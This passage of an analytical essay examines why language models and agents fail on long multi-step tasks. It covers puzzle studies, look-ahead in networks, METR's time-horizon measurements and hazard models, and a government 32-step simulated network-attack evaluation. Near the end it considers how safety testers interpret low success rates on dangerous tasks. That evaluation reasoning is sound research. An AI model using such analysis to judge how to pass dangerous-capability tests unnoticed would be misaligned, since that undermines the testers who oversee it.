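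This is good evidence that execution can cause the collapse, since the models had little left to plan. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A version of the formula with slower-growing noise fitted about as well, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers told it which method to use. If the mechanism is right, the failure starts with memory span, because the model can't reliably find the information it needs, and then appears as an error in control. The researchers did improve multiplication by having the model label each digit with its place, which makes the right digit easier to find. The smaller Gemini model with labels did better than the larger one without them.

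### The dispute over the puzzles

The paper drew immediate criticism. In a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that the solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take around 41,000 tokens, and 13 take 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. This can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cites outputs that include this explanation. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper, but answer that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end. A model that had only cut its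 answer short would have made no wrong moves before stopping.

The objection about River Crossing was clearly right. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original scoring marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study, makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. Their main finding on this puzzle still holds because most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

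Lawsen's most important objection was that writing out hundreds of moves tests execution more than planning. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably. The models therefore seem to have known a general method for solving puzzles far larger than the ones they failed. That doesn't prove they could have worked the method out themselves, since it appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programming for this reason, comparing it to using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand.

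The results in "The Illusion of Thinking" support the distinction between knowing a plan and carrying it out. When the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The paper interprets this as a sign of a deeper limitation in following logical steps. But if the models already knew the method, supplying it would make little difference, and ordinary slips in carrying it out could still cause the collapse.

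The method they supplied was also hard to follow because it was recursive. To move eight disks, the model first has to move seven, which requires moving six, and so on. It has to remember what remains to be done at every level, whereas MAKER's procedure needed only the current position and the previous move. A failure with the recursive method could therefore come from limited memory span as easily as from poor control fidelity.

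The method supplied for Checker Jumping was a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the lack of improvement on that puzzle is weak evidence of whether the models could carry out a plan they had.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random variation in the output caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. With this randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and slightly earlier. It failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18% of the time with randomness on. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but not compounding errors, because a model can also make the same errors every time it runs.

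The drop in written reasoning is harder to explain, because compounding errors would make a model fail more often on long puzzles but wouldn't make it write less. The model may have learned in training to give up on problems it rarely solved, or to shorten long answers. Either habit could also have caused some of the failures, and the published results don't show whether the failures or the shorter reasoning came first.

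*LEAD* (2026) separates some of these causes better. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then asks for each move and the resulting position. A wrong move shows that the model has misapplied the strategy, while a correct move followed by a wrong position shows that it has lost track of the puzzle.

### How newer models do

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including all of Apple's except Blocks World. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% past a certain size, which differed between puzzles. Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy.

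They conclude that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, reasoning that a system following a real algorithm should get worse gradually. But their paper also gives the formula *p*^*n*, which predicts a sharp collapse even for a system that follows a perfect algorithm and occasionally slips. They define the collapse point as the place where accuracy falls most steeply, which doesn't support their conclusion either, because every falling curve has such a point. The results do show that the pattern persisted in models newer than those Apple tested, though GPT-6 Astra is newer still.

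On a different kind of task, more recent models show the same gap between knowing a method and carrying it out. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models uncover a hidden rule one term at a time. Each term checks three of 12 input bits, and the rule's output depends on whether the number of active terms is odd or even. A model received the terms already found and 32 new examples, and had to identify the next term from 220 possibilities.

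| Terms already found | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms "depth", but it isn't compositional depth, because a model can check the known terms in any order. The task is hard because there are so many terms. With 127 terms, about half are switched on in each example, so using all 32 examples takes around 2,000 checks, and a single mistake changes an odd result to even or an even result to odd. The models could write out their reasoning and often succeeded with 15 terms, so the likely obstacles are control fidelity and memory span.

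An experiment with two smaller Qwen3 models supports this. After a model had solved one step by running a program, the researchers left the program and its output in the context but stopped the model from running any more code. Both models then got the next step right less than 1% of the time, even with three chances to revise. They had a working method in the context but couldn't carry it out without running code. Letting a model run code can therefore make its success rate jump without any improvement in the model itself.

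### Looking ahead without writing

Some networks look ahead inside a single forward pass. The best-known example is in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines search with a neural network. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares of a position like a token and gives a probability for every legal move. Without the rest of the program, it must choose a move without explicit search.

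*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network uses information about later moves to choose its current one. In difficult positions with one best line of play, disturbing the network's internal numbers for the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice. Some attention heads passed information between the squares where the first and third moves land. The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, so the network was using information about at least a short sequence of moves.

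The study found evidence that the network follows one line of moves, but didn't test whether it compares several. It also selected positions where looking ahead was especially useful. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override the result of looking ahead. A network may therefore find a good plan internally and still play a different move, which would be closer to a failure of control than of depth.

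Researchers have measured more directly how far ahead a language model can look in a single forward pass. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find routes through networks of points. With suitable training data, the transformers learned to compute the set of points reachable from each starting point, working on all the starting points in parallel and expanding the sets at each layer. The number of points they could search grew exponentially with the number of layers, much as in pointer doubling. But they had more trouble learning to search larger networks, and neither adding parameters nor having them write out their reasoning solved this.

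Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested whether models could discover a planning method for themselves. They used a star-shaped network in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. Given the links and the end of one branch, the model had to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model had to trace the links between the centre and the end. It got no help with the intermediate steps, and each training run used branches of only one length. The table gives the longest branches on which a model did detectably better than guessing.

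| Model | Steps ahead |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, on longer branches than in training | 8 |

GPT-4o could learn to look only two steps further ahead than the small transformer, which had just 1.6 million parameters. Larger models mainly became better at handling more branches. Each model went from success to guessing when a puzzle required one step more than its limit. During training, models first learned to name any point next to the centre, which gives chance accuracy. They then either found the complete method or just memorised the training examples. A partly correct method brought no improvement, so training gave them no signal towards the complete one.

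The number of layers can't explain the limit of five steps. Models trained on five steps could then handle up to eight, so the network had enough layers for the longer puzzles. But models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps didn't learn to use those layers and never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues report that small transformers in experiments by Saparov and colleagues could look at least 15 steps ahead when training included easier puzzles as well as hard ones. Changing the training examples could therefore produce a large jump in planning without any change to the network.

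Models seemed to run out of steps on branches longer than those they had trained on. In 95% of its wrong answers, Qwen 2.5 7B named a point on the correct branch but too far from the centre. It had apparently started from the end and stopped before reaching the centre. This is the clearest failure of compositional depth in these experiments, though it doesn't show whether the model had too few layers or had learned to use only some of them.

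Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out each step back from the end of the branch. These models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the test, after only 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps as they trained the small transformer. It reached six steps with two branches, twice as far as it had got by itself, but not on more complicated networks. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so it may be able to get further than seven steps with the same help.

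## Agents on long real tasks

Puzzles let researchers study one obstacle at a time, but real work usually combines several. An agent that spends hours repairing a large program has to plan, remember what it has already tried, and notice when a change has broken something else. It also chooses its own steps, so nobody can count them in advance. Researchers therefore measure the length of such a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

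### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable attempts, it uses an expert's estimate.

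The agent then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

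A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them. The human times are for people new to a project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

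### The trend and its limits

The horizons have grown enormously in three years.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. The individual values are much less certain than the upward trend. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 137 minutes on the original task suite and 214 minutes on the larger one that METR (2026) introduced in January, although METR reports that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the estimated horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

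METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could put an upper bound on its ability. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

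METR responded in November 2026 with new measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with task length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

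ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to check how far the human times can be trusted, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28% to 47%. Whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people remains untested. If it did, the recorded times would grow too slowly with difficulty, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

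A larger dispute is whether the tasks are realistic. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are not, because software scores them, no other agents take part, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours for the best models on METR's new suite. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do now.

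I'd put it less strongly — the numbers answer different questions.

METR's tasks are self-contained, while an OpenAI researcher's tasks depend on code and decisions that the agent may have no information about. Even inside OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

### A constant chance of failure

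An agent that can do a day's work often can't do two days' work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple reason. The agent may have the same chance of failing in each stretch of work that would take a human a minute, however far it has got. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

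The rate at which runs that haven't yet failed go on to fail is called the hazard. With a constant hazard, success on a task of length *t* is

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

so the 50% horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive element. This is *p*^*n* with minutes in place of steps, and it doesn't matter how anyone divides the task. Doubling the length squares the success rate.

If step errors are independent, the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. With a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it about four years after. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delays would be about six months and two years.

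Ord drew this curve over METR's data and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The ratio of the two horizons gives a rough check. The figures below come from METR's original suite, some of them second-hand through *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and *The Autonomous Frontier* (Zero Shot Press).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
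|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | | | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

Every ratio is below the prediction, and the last is less than a third of the predicted value. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Opus 4.5 was much better at long tasks than its predecessors but still failed surprisingly often at short ones.

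The 9% figure is uncertain, however. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a later analysis of the same suite, weighted and selected the tasks differently and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes. The slope of the curve in that analysis puts the 80% horizon at about 33 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

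Agents also succeeded on OpenAI's longer research tasks more often than a constant hazard would predict. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks in October would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the agents succeeded on 35%.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Success that drops quickly at first and slowly later suggests that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. Zhao describes two analyses from early 2026 that drew this conclusion. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve,

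success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

where *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. With κ at 0.6, doubling a task on which an agent succeeds half the time lowers its success to 35%, not 25%. Ord then gave up his earlier hypothesis and concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

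Ord had mentioned another explanation in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Lengthening tasks from zero to one hour reduces its successes by 27%, but lengthening them from eight hours to nine reduces its successes by only 4.5%, because nearly all the tasks it still completes at that length are easy ones. The 80% horizon is 22% of the 50% horizon, about the same ratio as for o3.

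Zhao shows that no amount of data of this kind can separate the two explanations. In the proof, each task has its own difficulty *Z*, and the agent completes it with probability

exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Within a task, the hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. A logistic curve with steepness β can come from any *k* greater than or equal to β, given a suitable spread of task difficulties. If β is 0.8, for example, a falling, constant or rising hazard can produce the same curve. We can infer the direction from the curve only if β is above 1, in which case the hazard must be rising.

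### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task. These repeated runs help show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some, which the curve leaves out. For example, an agent might succeed on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard for it, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, both attempts succeed 50% of the time.

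In Zhao's model, *k* can be calculated by comparing the probability of succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task with the probability of succeeding once at a longer task. Two attempts at the one-hour task face twice the total hazard of one attempt. If the hazard is constant, a single two-hour task does too, so the two probabilities should match. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour adds less than the first, so the matching task is longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours. In general, the matching task is 2^(1/*k*) times as long as the original.

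The table shows three agents with the same curve, where β is 0.8, on tasks at their 50% horizon.

| Hazard within a task | One attempt succeeds | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| falls (*k* = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| constant (*k* = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| rises (*k* = 2) | 50% | 43% |

METR's summary of GPT-5 allows a crude comparison. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on average in the mixed third, two attempts at the same task would both succeed at least about 42% of the time. This is closer to the figure for the rising hazard than to either of the others.

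Zhao's full analysis covers METR's two public releases of individual runs, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval showed a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models showed a rising one, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. GPT-5 was as likely to complete a task about 1.23 times as long (interval 1.09 to 1.45) as to succeed in both of two attempts at the original. The newer release is less clear. Three of the five leading models with runs that could be compared across batches showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks with measured human times.

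These results rest on several assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- Two attempts at a task must be independent once we know how hard the task is. A shared software fault could make them fail together and create the appearance of a rising hazard, which is why Zhao compared batches.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR must not have rerun tasks for reasons connected with their results.
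- The logistic curve must be the right shape.
- An eight-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for seven more hours.

The last assumption is probably the hardest to accept. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, and an eight-hour task may involve harder ideas from the start. Zhao accepts the alternative explanation that difficulty for the agent may grow faster than the time a human needs. To settle this, researchers would have to cut long tasks into sections of different lengths, run each section repeatedly, and insert errors to see whether agents recover.

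A hazard that rises during a task would be consistent with experiments in which a model's early mistakes made later ones more likely. A falling hazard would suggest that agents adapt to the task and correct their mistakes. So far, there is some qualified evidence that the hazard rises within tasks and no good evidence that it falls.

The choice of curve has little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect on horizons at high reliability. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard, 24 minutes on a logistic curve with β at 1, and just under a minute on a curve as shallow as the one implied by Opus 4.5's published horizons. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

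### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In results from April and May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

Going from half the attack to the whole of it sounds like a leap. But suppose each step has the same probability *p* of success and a run ends at its first failure. The average number of completed steps is

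*p* + *p*² + … + *p*^32 = *p*(1 − *p*^32) / (1 − *p*)

To average 16 steps, a model needs a *p* of about 0.954. At that accuracy, *p*^32 is 22%, so the model should finish the whole attack in more than one of every five attempts, though it would still have an 8% chance of never finishing in ten. To finish 30% of the time, it would need a *p* of 0.963. By this estimate, a model that finishes 30% of the time could have a step error rate only a fifth lower than one that averages 16 steps.

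Three successes in ten is also a very rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Steps in a real attack are unlikely to be equally hard, and the average says little about completion if they aren't.

| How runs go | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Every step equally hard | 16 | 22% |
| Every run stops at the 17th step | 16 | 0% |
| Half the runs fail at the first step, the rest finish | 16 | 50% |

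The second pattern allows the most sudden change. Suppose a model gets each of 31 of the 32 steps right 99% of the time but can never do the other, so it never finishes the task. If its successor does that step 90% of the time and is no better at anything else, it finishes 66% of its attempts. The average number of steps completed may not show how close the first model was, because if the impossible step comes fifth, the model completes only about four steps per run.

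A run may also end because the agent uses up its computing budget rather than because it takes a wrong step. If the agent can retry each step until it works, more computation alone could let it finish the task.

### Machines with more and more parts

*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, reports scores by the number of steps. Models wrote programs that build simulated machines in Blender, a 3D graphics program. In one set of tasks, a model saw a picture of a machine with 4 to 13 stages, made of parts such as ramps, domino chains and seesaws, and had to reproduce it so that each stage set off the next.

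Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results. It gave each stage and its connection to the next up to 10 points, and a machine's score is the average, so the scores aren't completion rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 5.25 when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 2.47 when it wrote the program directly and Codex fixed only errors that stopped the program from running. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.08 through Anthropic's Claude Code and 1.84 when it wrote the program directly.

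Scores fell as the machines got longer, but the pattern varied by system. Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five stages when it wrote programs directly. Fable 5.1 with Claude Code and Astra without Codex both declined gradually, to roughly a fifth of their short-machine scores by 13 stages. Astra with Codex declined least. The same model's score can therefore fall suddenly or gradually depending on the software around it. Being able to run a program and revise it probably helps, though Peng and colleagues didn't test which feature of the coding agents made the difference.

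Compounding can't fully explain the fall to a fifth. Suppose every stage is equally likely to work and a failed stage prevents all later ones from starting. The average score still counts the early stages, so the score at 13 stages would be at least 4/13, or 31%, of the score at four. So either individual stages became harder in longer machines, perhaps because the model has to fit more parts into one space, or the judge marked them more severely. GPT-6 Astra also helped create the tasks and reference animations, which may have given it an advantage.

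### When a low completion rate is reassuring

Safety testers often need to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task at all. A few failures in a row are weak evidence that it can't. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to 1%.

Even a low success rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But if the first failure alerts the defenders, the relevant rate is the one for a single attempt. Testers therefore need to consider the consequences of failure in the real setting as well as how often it happens.

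Testers also need to know where the runs fail. Two models might each complete a task once in 100,000 attempts for different reasons. The first has five difficult steps, each with a 10% success rate, while the second has only one difficult step, which it almost never gets right. If a new tool or a human accomplice makes one difficult step certain, the first model still succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, but the second succeeds every time. Testers can tell the models apart by starting runs just after each difficult step. A low completion rate is much more reassuring if the model still fails at several later points when given plenty of computation and the best available software.

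An average over many tasks can also mislead because a 10% success rate might mean that a model has a small chance on every task, or that it reliably completes one task in ten. METR's repeated runs are often closer to the second case. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. An attacker can choose tasks the model reliably completes, so testers should report results for each task as well as the average.

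A reassuring result may not last long. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model succeeds only 0.4% of the time on a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon. But if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then in about 11 months a new model will complete that same task half the time.
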